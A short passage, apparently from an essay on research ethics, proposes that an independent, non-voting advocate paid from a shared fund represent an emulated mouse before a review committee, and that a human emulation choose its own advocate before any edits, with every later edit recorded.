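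For the mouse run, it seems better to have an advocate outside the committee than on it. The advocate would read the same reports as the members and argue at every review for whatever is best for this mouse, which may sometimes mean keeping it running. They could pause the run and appeal a decision to resume it, but they would have no vote. The five members would remain judges, which mostly answers the FDA's concern. A shared fund, not the laboratory, should choose and pay the advocate.

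A human emulation should choose its own advocate and be able to dismiss them. The laboratory could still interfere by editing the emulation to trust a particular candidate. The emulation should therefore choose before anyone edits it, and the advocate should see a record of every later edit.
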